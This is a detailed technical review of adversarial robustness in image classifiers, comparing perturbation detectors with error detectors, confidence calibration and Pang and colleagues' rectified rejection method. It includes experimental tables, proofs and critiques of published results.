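Flagging a correctly classified image does not raise the system's robust accuracy. One adversarially trained classifier had 55.88% accuracy under an adaptive attack. The detector flagged 73.03% of the perturbed images and raised the system's robust accuracy to 83.08%, a gain of 27.20 points. That works out to flagging about 62% of the misclassified images and about 82% of the correctly classified ones, so the large measured gain came from a detector that was more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. The attack tried to evade the detector, which may explain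 part of this pattern. On two much less robust classifiers, with 6.84% and 12.71% accuracy under attack, the detector flagged errors three to five times as often as correct answers.

Other researchers leave failed attacks out of the test. *MEAD* (2022), a framework that tests detectors against many attacks at once, discards perturbed images that don't fool the classifier. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18, this would leave 10,000 clean images and 4,642 perturbed ones, and the labels "perturbed" and "wrong" would agree on 88.2% of them, compared with 64.5% when failed attacks are included. All the remaining disagreement would come from clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and the test wouldn't measure how the detector handles the 5,358 discarded images.

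AutoAttack can have a similar effect. As Pang and colleagues explain, it returns a perturbed image if the attack succeeds and the clean image if it fails. Every altered image in its output is therefore an error, so a rejector that only detects alterations would appear to detect errors. Their trained rejector raised accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32% on AutoAttack's output, compared with a gain of about four points under PGD-10. The attacks differ in other ways too, but a rejector can gain from telling altered images from clean ones only on AutoAttack's output, because PGD-10 alters every image.

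### Weak attacks on standardly trained models

The standardly trained ResNet-18's 0.22% accuracy depends on the attack, PGD, as well as on the training. Yun and colleagues attacked a standardly trained ResNet-110, which had 92.49% clean accuracy, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero, but it still classified 25.75% of images correctly under the single-step FGSM and 47.17% under their version of the Carlini/Wagner attack. On an even mix of clean and perturbed images, the labels "perturbed" and "misclassified" would therefore match for 96% of images under PGD, 83% under FGSM and 73% under Carlini/Wagner. The 73% is closer to the figure for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 than to the figure for the standardly trained one.

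One detector, fitted only on clean images, responded to alterations in an image but little to whether the classifier's label was right. It looks for inconsistencies between the network's layers and for outputs that change too much when the image is slightly transformed. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it flagged 90.46% of the Carlini/Wagner images, and the system's robust accuracy was 96.14%. These figures imply that it flagged about 93% of the images that fooled the classifier and about 88% of those that did not. If it flagged exactly 5% of clean images, the published accuracies imply that it flagged only about 15% of the classifier's errors on them.

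A small perturbation budget can also leave many of the classifier's answers correct. In an ℓ2 experiment on the undefended classifier, Yun and colleagues measured 39.97% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, 6.21% at 0.2 and 0.74% at 0.3, apparently on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Accuracy fell to zero at 0.6, the budget they chose for testing the detector, so every perturbed image in that test was an error.

### Weak attacks and large budgets on adversarially trained models

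The gap on an adversarially trained model can be much wider than the ResNet-18 figures suggest. An attacker who can't see the network's weights may compute perturbations on another network and hope that they transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network this way, generating the attacks on a standardly trained copy. The network classified 86.0% of the resulting PGD images correctly, almost as many as without an attack and nearly twice as many as under PGD-20 computed on the network itself. Of every 10,000 such images, a perfect perturbation detector would reject 8,600 correct answers to catch 1,400 errors. Its AUC for finding errors on an even mix of clean and transferred images would be about 0.51.

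Larger budgets have the opposite effect. Pang and colleagues checked that their attack was working by running PGD-10 with increasing budgets on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with their rejection module. The accuracies below were measured before rejection.

| Budget | Accuracy | Correct answers in 10,000 perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 54.40% | 5,440 |
| 16/255 | 33.56% | 3,356 |
| 32/255 | 19.80% | 1,980 |
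| 64/255 | 6.71% | 671 |
| 128/255 | 0.95% | 95 |

Other experiments show the same decline. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell below 50% when PGD perturbations exceeded an ℓ∞ size of 8, and cites this as evidence that such a network still needs a detector. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), iterative attacks with growing budgets reduced accuracy to zero on all eight CIFAR-10 models, including the adversarially trained ones.

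At a large enough perturbation budget, a model misclassifies nearly every perturbed image, whether its training was standard or adversarial. The two targets still differ on the clean images that the model misclassifies. Pang and colleagues' plain adversarially trained network makes 1,733 such errors, so on an even mix of clean and perturbed images, the targets could agree on at most 91.3% of inputs even if every attack succeeded.

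Very large perturbation budgets also make it hard to define what counts as a wrong prediction. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses perturbations of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, about 32/255, to produce visible changes, and notes that changes of this size could alter an image's true class. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could recover the original label. A perturbation detector and an error detector would both naturally reject the square.

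### When the operator wants to know about attacks

Some operators want to detect attacks even when they fail, because a failed attack is evidence that someone is probing the system, and the next attempt may succeed. An error detector that works as intended does not flag failed attacks, which make up more than half of the attempts on the adversarially trained ResNet-18. Perturbation detection is therefore the right target for these operators. Raghuram and colleagues describe one such use, in which an expert, possibly another machine-learning system, analyzes flagged inputs.

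An operator may not need to know which inputs an attacker altered. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* also describes a statistical test that compares a set of inputs with normal data. The test's statistical confidence falls as the set shrinks, and it can't identify individual adversarial inputs, so it can't serve as a rejector. An operator could still use it to detect an attack in progress.

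A system can flag an image as suspicious and still return its label. The operator can log the image for investigation and use a separate error score to decide whether to refuse an answer. Adversarial training may even make attacks easier to detect. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector based on the classifier's margin, which reflects how far an input is from a change of label. It reports that the detector caught more attacks at a given false alarm rate after a CIFAR-10 VGG16 was adversarially trained.

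## How adversarial training changes the signals that detectors read

In 2021, Pang and colleagues tested how well several detectors designed for standardly trained networks could detect misclassified inputs, rather than altered ones, on an adversarially trained network. All of them did worse than simply using the network's confidence, even though confidence fails completely on a standardly trained network under attack.

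### Feature-based detectors on an adversarially trained network

Pang and colleagues attached the detectors to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and retuned them. Kernel density used 1,000 correctly classified training images per class. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) used 10,000 correctly classified training images and 600 neighbours, after tests of ten neighbour counts. They also used three Gaussian models: one with a single covariance matrix for all classes, one with a separate matrix for each class, and a Gaussian mixture.

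The attack, PGD-100 with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255, targeted only the classifier. The table shows how well each score detected errors.

| Score | Clean: AUC | Clean: TPR-95 accuracy | PGD-100: AUC | PGD-100: TPR-95 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.618 | 82.59% | 0.588 | 53.12% |
| LID | 0.712 | 84.02% | 0.660 | 54.92% |
| Gaussian, one covariance | 0.453 | 82.35% | 0.461 | 52.67% |
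| Gaussian, one per class | 0.664 | 84.51% | 0.589 | 53.88% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.703 | 85.44% | 0.607 | 54.35% |
| Confidence | 0.857 | 86.52% | 0.768 | 57.30% |

Without any rejection, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.58% of images correctly under the weaker PGD-10 attack. Kernel density reached 53.12%, so rejection brought little or no benefit. Tuning made less difference than the choice of score. Across the ten neighbour counts tested, LID's AUC under PGD-10 ranged from 0.590 to 0.661, still well below that of confidence.

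On CIFAR-100, also with a ResNet-18 but under PGD-10, LID had an AUC of 0.668 and a TPR-95 accuracy of 31.60%. Kernel density had 0.532 and 30.23%. The Gaussian models had AUCs between 0.412 and 0.593 and accuracies between 29.67% and 31.40%. Rejectors trained together with the network had higher AUCs, from 0.743 to 0.782. Pang and colleagues report no result for plain confidence on this dataset, so the evidence for its advantage over the feature-based scores comes from CIFAR-10.

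### Feature geometry and the change of target

Pang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shape of the features. They plotted the features of both kinds of network with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tends to keep close neighbours together. The adversarially trained network's features looked much less regular. This would violate the assumptions of the older detectors, most obviously the Gaussian model that uses a single covariance matrix for all classes. Giving each class its own matrix raised the AUC under attack from 0.461 to 0.589, which fits this explanation.

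The t-SNE plot is weak evidence. A ResNet-18 represents each image as 512 numbers, which t-SNE reduces to two. This doesn't reliably preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them, and a different setting or random start can change the plot. Measuring how widely each class spreads and how much the classes overlap in all 512 dimensions would be a more direct test.

Irregular class shapes explain some of the failures better than others. Kernel density doesn't assume any particular shape and requires only that correctly classified images lie closer to the training images of their predicted class than misclassified ones do. Irregular classes should therefore cause it little trouble unless they also overlap or spread out thinly. The single-covariance Gaussian model fails in a different way, with an AUC below 0.5, which means it tends to rank errors above correct answers. Reversing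 its ranking would give an AUC of 0.539 on CIFAR-10 and 0.588 on CIFAR-100, the latter nearly matching the 0.593 that the model with separate covariance matrices achieved.

The older detectors may also have done better because their task was different. Their results on standardly trained networks, such as those of Feinman and colleagues, were for detecting attacked images, so they differ from Pang and colleagues' results in both the network and the task. Even a perfect perturbation detector would have an AUC of only 0.5 on Pang and colleagues' task, however regular the features were.

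The clean images help to separate the two causes because they contain no alterations to detect. The feature-based scores did worse than confidence on these images too, with AUCs of at most 0.712 compared with 0.857, so they are poor at finding this network's errors even without an attack. Attributing this to adversarial training would also require the scores' AUCs for a standardly trained network's errors on clean images, which Pang and colleagues don't report. Results on attacked images can't replace them, because the standardly trained network got almost all of those images wrong.

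Other results show that features matter even when the target stays the same. Under PGD-10, replacing the adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a wider network, WRN-34-10, raised kernel density's AUC from 0.587 to 0.674 and LID's from 0.661 to 0.690. Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 73% of perturbed images on one adversarially trained classifier, so traces of an alteration can also survive adversarial training. Both causes probably contribute to the older detectors' poor results, in unknown proportions.

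### Why a standardly trained network is confidently wrong

A network computes confidence from its class scores, called logits. The last step, the softmax, divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. PGD raises the loss by lowering the probability of the true class, which increases the total probability of the other classes because all the probabilities add up to one. The attack continues after the label changes, and raising the logit of the wrong class still increases the loss, so the remaining steps make the error more confident.

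Suppose a photo of a cat gets a logit of 8 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The network classifies the photo as a cat with 99.5% confidence. If the attack lowers the cat logit to 0 and raises the dog logit to 10, the network classifies the altered photo as a dog with 99.96% confidence. Any confidence threshold that accepts the original photo also accepts the altered one.

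Standard training computes the loss only on unaltered images, so it does not limit how far an attack can move the logits within the perturbation budget. The few images still classified correctly under attack usually have a reduced probability for the true class, so a confidence threshold tends to reject them before it rejects the errors. This would explain why rejection slightly lowered the standardly trained ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10.

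### Why adversarial training makes confident errors rarer

Adversarial training does include these errors in the loss, and a confident error adds a great deal to it. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, derived a bound from this:

1. Suppose that some perturbation within the budget gives a wrong class a probability of at least p.
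2. The true class then has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the worst-case loss on that image is at least −log(1 − p).
3. Let ρ be the average worst-case loss over all images. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average ρ can reach a value a in at most a share ρ/a of cases.

Together these give

$$\Pr\big[\text{some perturbation gives a wrong class probability} \ge p\big] \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}.$$

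If ρ is 0.5, the bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. An attacker may still be able to change many labels, but can cause high-confidence errors on far fewer images. The result depends on the loss function. With squared loss, the bound is ρ/p², which approaches ρ instead of zero as p approaches 1.

The bound applies to the true worst-case loss on new images, and PGD can only underestimate that loss. A low loss on training images also doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

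Wu and colleagues tested the idea on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and a standardly trained version of it. For each of 300 random test images, they searched for a perturbation of at most 0.030 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 8/255) that produced a wrong label with at least 0.9 confidence. They found one for 277 images on the standardly trained network and for 26 on the adversarially trained one.

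They then took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and used a stronger version of PGD to find the most confident wrong label for each. This makes the attack adaptive, since it is designed to get past a confidence threshold. The table gives the results for the adversarially trained network. The third and fourth columns show the share of images for which the attack produced a wrong label, and the last column shows the share of clean images that the rejector accepted.

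| Budget | Confidence threshold | Wrong label without rejection | Wrong label accepted | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

On the standardly trained network, a confidence threshold of 0.99 lowered the attack's success at the smallest budget only from 99.3% to 98.9%. On the adversarially trained network, confidence worked well at that budget but much less well at 0.030, the budget used in training. At 0.030, a threshold strict enough to reject nearly a quarter of the clean images still accepted a wrong label for 16% of the images when they were attacked.

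At a budget of 0.030, the second experiment found wrong labels with at least 0.9 confidence for 29.7% of images, compared with 8.7% (26 of 300) in the first. The second set contained only images that the network classified correctly, which should have made such labels harder to find. The first search must therefore have missed many confident errors, and Wu and colleagues' estimate from it, that at most 18.7% of images have such an error, is too low.

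Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure at 0.030. PGD may search only a small part of such a large region during training, and the region may contain so much near-random noise that no network could label all of it correctly. They propose training the network to label inputs correctly only within a smaller budget, such as 0.010, and to have low confidence outside it.

### How many errors remain after rejection

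The PGD-10 attack in Pang and colleagues' experiment didn't try to raise the classifier's confidence. Even so, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassified about 43% of the attacked inputs that weren't rejected.

The number of errors the rejector accepted depends on how many correct answers its threshold rejected. If it rejected 5% of the correct answers, it must have accepted about 3,800 of the network's 4,642 errors on perturbed images (82%). If it rejected 20%, it accepted about 3,200 (69%). On clean images, rejecting 5% of correct answers would mean accepting about 1,130 of 1,733 errors (65%).

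Confidence is therefore a moderately useful signal on this network. Its AUC of 0.768 under PGD-100 means that when a correct answer is paired with an error, the error has the higher confidence almost a quarter of the time.

### Overconfidence in 71 pairs of networks

These experiments used only a few networks. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with standardly trained networks of the same architectures. They trained the standard CIFAR networks themselves, without extra data, and used existing ones for ImageNet.

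They tested the networks on clean images, under PGD and under Squares, a gradient-free attack that alters the image at random within the budget until the predicted label changes. They defined overconfidence as a network's average confidence in its wrong predictions. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images, but they were also generally less confident in their correct predictions. Under PGD, the standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

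They also report how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors for a few CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the AUCs for two architectures:

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WRN-28-10 | Standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WRN-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

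An AUC of 0.094 means that the standardly trained network was more confident in the error in about 91% of pairs. Its AUC of 0.835 under Squares fits the explanation above, because Squares stops when the label changes and doesn't make the error more confident. On clean images, both standardly trained networks had the higher AUC. In these examples, adversarial training improved the confidence signal under attack and slightly weakened it on clean images.

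The AUCs of about 0.96 under PGD are far higher than Pang and colleagues' 0.768 under PGD-100. Different test images may explain much of the gap. In one of their analyses, Grabinski and colleagues compare correct answers on clean images with errors on attacked ones. Separating these groups is easier than separating correct answers from errors when all the images are attacked, because an attack also lowers confidence in many answers that stay correct. The higher AUCs are therefore not good evidence that confidence could be used to find most errors among attacked images.

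Architecture also influences confidence. An adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with a modified downsampling step (the step that shrinks feature maps between layers) had an AUC of 0.983 under PGD, compared with 0.959 for the PreActResNet-18 in the table. Grabinski and colleagues saw a smaller gain from a learnable activation function, but had only one such network to test.

### Overconfidence and calibration

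A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A network with low confidence on its errors can still be poorly calibrated, because it may also be underconfident in its correct answers.

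As Pang and colleagues point out, if confidence is calibrated on the inputs a system receives, accepting only those with confidence above t gives an accuracy of at least t. But calibration doesn't ensure that many inputs pass the threshold or that confidence separates correct answers from errors. For example, a network that gave every image 54% confidence and classified 54% of them correctly would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

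Pang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained ResNet-18 was well calibrated, at least under PGD-10, the attack used in its training. But *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, found that most of its ℓ∞-robust networks were significantly underconfident on unaltered images. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 21%, compared with 4% for the standardly trained network.

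Developers can correct some of this by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant τ before the softmax. Values of τ below 1 raise confidence. *RobustBench* reports that using the best τ for each network greatly reduced the gap in ECE but did not close it. Scaling never changes the predicted label, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. In an example adapted from Pang and colleagues, one image has logits of 0, −1 and −1000, and another has 0, −2 and −2. At τ = 1 their confidences are 73% and 79%, but at τ = 2 they are 62% and 58%. A developer who rescales a network should therefore measure its AUC again.

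Grabinski and colleagues report a very different comparison for clean CIFAR-10 images, with an average ECE of 0.67 for standardly trained networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. The first figure can't be an ordinary ECE if the standardly trained networks are overconfident, as the paper describes them. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in any group of predictions it can exceed accuracy by at most the group's error rate. Overconfidence can therefore add no more to a network's ECE than its overall error rate, which was between 4% and 13% for most of these networks. *RobustBench*'s 4% is much more plausible. The finding that robust networks are less confident in their errors doesn't depend on the ECE figures, and Grabinski and colleagues write that robust networks aren't always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

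### Attacks and corruptions not used in training

An attacker can use a different attack from the one the developer trained against. When Pang and colleagues doubled the PGD-100 budget to 16/255, plain confidence became less reliable. Its AUC fell from 0.768 to 0.685, and TPR-95 accuracy fell from 57.30% to 34.77%. Confidence remained useful when the norm changed, with an AUC of 0.783 under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 128/255.

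Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) is meant to keep confidence low on unseen attacks by training the network to give perturbed images nearly uniform class probabilities. With perturbations of 16/255, its TPR-95 accuracy was 45.12%, about ten points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. At 8/255, its accuracy was 51.68%, compared with 57.30% for ordinary adversarial training, and an attack that targets each wrong class in turn reduced CCAT's accuracy to 34.21%.

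Grabinski and colleagues conclude from their tests with Squares that robust networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training. They report that robust and standardly trained networks detect errors about equally well, both on clean images and under Squares. Their evidence is mixed, since both adversarially trained networks in the table above had higher AUCs under Squares than their standardly trained counterparts. The attack also seems to have been weak on the CIFAR datasets, where standardly trained networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of robust ones. But on ImageNet, Squares reduced a standardly trained ResNet-50 to 11.48% accuracy, while three adversarially trained ones kept between 42% and 57%.

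Adversarial training can also improve calibration on images with ordinary corruptions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) measured calibration on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with effects such as blur, noise and fog. ℓ2 adversarial training reduced the ECE from 16.6% to 10.5%, or from 11.3% to 5.8% when both networks used the best temperature. However, Grabinski and colleagues found that for changes that affect an image's colours, including fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, the confidence of robust networks was a worse guide to errors than that of standardly trained ones.

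### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

The link between robustness and calibration seems to differ within one network and across many. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) grouped clean test images by how hard they were to attack on a standardly trained network. The network tended to be overconfident on the easily attacked images, and its ECE was close to zero on the most robust ones. This doesn't imply that making the whole network more robust will improve its calibration.

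*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet networks and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error. In a comparison of 11 adversarially trained networks with their standardly trained counterparts, average calibration error was slightly higher after adversarial training (0.0068 versus 0.0056), but the evidence for a difference was weak (p < 0.2). Hesse and colleagues note that earlier studies used fewer and older models, which can lead to contradictory findings. These results are evidence against a general improvement in calibration, but adversarial training could still reduce overconfidence, because calibration error also includes underconfidence.

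*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) is more favourable to adversarial training. It examines attacks on the uncertainty estimates of 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, with budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. It concludes that adversarially trained networks resist these attacks and, in a case study, that they also resist attacks on their calibration.

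*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, adding uncertainty calibration to adversarial tuning gave higher robust accuracy, lower expected calibration error and better error detection than existing methods. The confidence signal after adversarial tuning could therefore still be improved.

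A classifier with high robust accuracy can still have unreliable confidence scores, because an attack can change the confidence without changing the label. *CalCErt* (2026) makes this point about medical image classifiers and proposes a method for proving limits on how much ℓ2 perturbations can worsen their calibration.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives an example of such an attack, which lowered a network's confidence in its correct classification of a photo of a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%. A confidence rejector would refuse the altered photo, so an attacker could use this method to make a system reject inputs that it classifies correctly. The paper proposes adding these images to the training data, and reports that doing so alongside ordinary adversarial training produced a network that was both robust and well calibrated.

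## Training a rejector to predict the model's errors

Confidence misses many errors because it measures how strongly a network favours the label it predicts, whether or not that label is right. A developer can instead train a rejector to predict whether the label is right. Pang and colleagues did this in 2021, starting from a quantity that would be an excellent rejection score but can't be computed by the time the rejector must decide.

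### True confidence

True confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so it equals the model's confidence when the predicted label is right. A researcher can compute it on a labelled test set, but an operator can't compute it at deployment, when the correct class is unknown.

Pang and colleagues used true confidence as the rejection score for their two ResNet-18 networks. At TPR-95, it raised the standardly trained network's accuracy to 100% on clean images and under PGD-10. On the adversarially trained network, accuracy was 96.55% on clean images and 88.75% under PGD-10, compared with 87.39% and 57.23% for confidence. If true confidence rejected exactly 5% of the correct answers under attack, it would accept about 650 errors on 10,000 images, compared with about 3,800 for confidence.

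True confidence works so well because, among inputs with confidence above 1/2, it is above 1/2 exactly when the prediction is right. To prove this lemma, let f(x)[k] be the probability of class k, ŷ the predicted class and y the true class, and suppose f(x)[ŷ] > 1/2.

- If the prediction is right, ŷ and y are the same class, so f(x)[y] = f(x)[ŷ] > 1/2.
- If the prediction is wrong, ŷ and y are different classes whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so f(x)[y] ≤ 1 − f(x)[ŷ] < 1/2.

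Suppose a network gives these probabilities to a photo of a cat and to an altered copy of another cat photo:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Other eight classes | Confidence | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, labelled "cat" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Altered, labelled "dog" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Any confidence threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the error. A threshold of 1/2 on true confidence separates the two. It would work equally well if fog or an odd camera angle had caused the error.

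The lemma fails for less confident predictions. A network might correctly label a bird with a probability of 0.40, then mislabel a ship as "airplane" with a probability of 0.46 while assigning 0.44 to "ship". True confidence is then higher for the error (0.44) than for the correct prediction (0.40). Adversarially trained networks make many such low-confidence predictions, which explains why true confidence reached 88.75% under attack rather than 100%. A threshold of 1/2 would always give 100% accuracy on the accepted inputs, but it could reject far more than 5% of the correct predictions.

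### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues train the network to estimate true confidence from the image. Their estimate, rectified confidence, is the ordinary confidence multiplied by a learned factor A(x) between 0 and 1:

$$R(x) = f(x)[\hat y]\cdot A(x).$$

The ideal factor is A\*(x) = f(x)[y] / f(x)[ŷ]. It equals 1 whenever the prediction is right, and for the altered cat above it is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. Training proceeds batch by batch:

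1. Perturb the images with PGD-10, as in ordinary adversarial training. The attack raises the classifier's loss and ignores the rejector.
2. Run the network on the perturbed images. It has two output heads on top of the same layers. The usual head gives the class probabilities. The second, a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units, turns the same 512 features into A(x).
3. Compute the true confidence T, using the training label, and the rectified confidence R.
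4. Add a rejection loss to the usual classification loss, with equal weight:

$$-T\log R-(1-T)\log(1-R).$$

5. Update the shared layers and both heads to lower the sum.

The rejection loss is smallest when R equals T. For the altered cat, a factor of 1 gives R = 0.75 and a loss of 1.22. A factor of 0.2 gives R = 0.15, which equals T, and reduces the loss to 0.42, the lowest possible for that image.

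In step 5, the network could lower the rejection loss by changing the classifier's probabilities instead of the factor. Pang and colleagues limit this by stopping gradients, which means treating a number as a constant when computing the updates. They always do this for T. Otherwise, the rejection loss would affect the probability of the true class, and the best classifier for the combined loss would no longer give each class its actual probability. They also hold the confidence constant when the prediction is right, so that training doesn't concentrate on images the network already classifies correctly. When the prediction is wrong, they don't hold the confidence constant, so the rejection loss can lower the probability of the wrong label as well as the factor.

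The second head adds very little training time or storage. An epoch (one pass through the training images) took about 320 seconds instead of 316, and the saved model grew from 44.74 to 45.27 megabytes.

A simpler design would train the second head on yes-or-no labels for whether the prediction is right. Pang and colleagues object that such labels are the same for every error, so differences between the scores of two errors may reflect only which image was easier to fit. True confidence is a graded target that distinguishes a near miss from a large error. Their evidence is mixed. Dividing the logits in the rejection loss by a temperature of 1/8 pushes the target towards 0 or 1, close to a yes-or-no label. This lowered the AUC under PGD-10 from 0.776 to 0.741, but raised TPR-95 accuracy from 58.39% to 61.12%. On clean images, TPR-95 accuracy fell from 86.91% to 85.18%.

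### The separability theorem

The lemma is about true confidence, and a trained factor only approximates the ideal one. Pang and colleagues therefore measure the error in the factor with a number ξ between 0 and 1. The factor has error ξ at an input x if

$$|A(x)-A^*(x)|\le \xi/2.$$

A bound on the ratio of A to A\* also leads to the same result. The theorem applies to one correctly classified and one misclassified input when both have confidence above 1/(2 − ξ) and the factor has error ξ at both. Rectified confidence is then above 1/2 for the correct prediction and below 1/2 for the wrong one.

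The proof extends that of the lemma. Let c be the confidence, so that c(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2.

- If the prediction is right, A\* is 1 and A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R ≥ c(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2.
- If the prediction is wrong, cA\* is the true confidence, which is at most 1 − c. Then R ≤ 1 − c + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

With ξ = 0.5, for example, the theorem covers inputs with confidence above 2/3 if the factor is within 0.25 of its ideal value. Both cat photos exceed that confidence. If their factors are also within 0.25 of ideal, rectified confidence is at least 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 for the original and at most 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.3375 for the altered one. With ξ = 0, the theorem reduces to the lemma. As ξ approaches 1, the required confidence approaches 100%, so hardly any input qualifies.

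An operator can't check the condition, because the ideal factor depends on the true label. The operator can only fix a confidence threshold γ, and the theorem then covers every accepted input at which ξ is below 2 − 1/γ. For γ = 0.8, the factor must be within 0.375 of the ideal. Pang and colleagues write that the property prevents an attacker from fooling the classifier and the rejector at once. That holds only where the factor is accurate enough, and an attacker can search for inputs where it isn't.

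The share of inputs that meet the condition therefore has to be measured. Pang and colleagues compare learning a factor with ξ = 0.1 to a classification task with 20 classes, because the range from 0 to 1 divides into 20 intervals of width 0.05. A network that gets 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, may get 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, so they expect between 70% and 90% of test inputs to meet the condition. The analogy is loose, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for inputs that fail the condition. They acknowledge as a limitation that only about half of adversarial inputs benefit from the theorem.

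In their experiments, Pang and colleagues drop the confidence condition and rank inputs by rectified confidence alone, because having two thresholds makes it hard to control how many correct answers the system refuses.

### The gain over plain confidence

The table compares plain confidence on an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 with rectified confidence on one that has the second head. All attacks are PGD-100 with ten restarts.

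| CIFAR-10 test images | Confidence: AUC | Rectified: AUC | Confidence: TPR-95 accuracy | Rectified: TPR-95 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.857 | 0.861 | 86.52% | 86.91% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 57.30% | 58.21% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 34.77% | 35.32% |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | 0.783 | 0.796 | 69.10% | 70.24% |

Rectified confidence does better in every row, but the gain at 8/255 is very small. Of every thousand accepted answers, about 418 are still wrong, which is about nine fewer. Of every thousand pairs of one correct answer and one error, it puts eight more in the right order. Chance variation in the 10,000 test images alone gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.005, and the comparison includes no measure of spread over repeated training runs.

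Even this gain may not come entirely from the rejector, because the two scores come from different networks. Before any rejection, the network with the second head classified 54.40% of images correctly under PGD-10, and the ordinary network 53.58%. That 0.82-point difference is nearly as large as the 0.91-point gain at TPR-95 under PGD-100.

An ablation (a test that removes or replaces parts of a method) suggests the same thing. Under PGD-10, a rejector called "RR (Con.)", which the paper doesn't define, had an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.776 for rectified confidence. If the name means the plain confidence of the network trained with the second head, the rejection loss improved the classifier's own confidence, and multiplying by the learned factor added nothing. The factor alone had a lower AUC, 0.765.

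Rectified rejection helped more where the network's own confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. On a network trained with CCAT, which teaches low confidence on perturbed images, it raised the AUC from 0.806 to 0.909 on clean images and from 0.637 to 0.662 under attack at 8/255. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the AUC at 8/255 rose from 0.774 to 0.786. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified rejection did no better than plain confidence.

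### Attacks on the rejector itself

The PGD-100 attack above targets only the classifier. Pang and colleagues also designed five adaptive attacks, each with 500 steps and ten restarts. Each attack either raises the classifier's loss or acts directly on its confidence, and adds a weighted term for fooling the rejector. They report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines, which did worse than under PGD-100. When the attack tried each wrong class in turn, the TPR-95 accuracy of a confidence rejector on the ordinary adversarially trained network fell five points to 52.19%.

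In a second test they used Carlini and Wagner's method to search for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would cause a misclassification the rejector would accept. A change of about 15/255 fooled the classifier alone, but fooling the rejector as well took 38.58/255. The equivalent figure was 30.48/255 for SelectiveNet (described below) and 37.54/255 for energy-based detection, which trains a score computed from all the logits to differ between right and wrong predictions.

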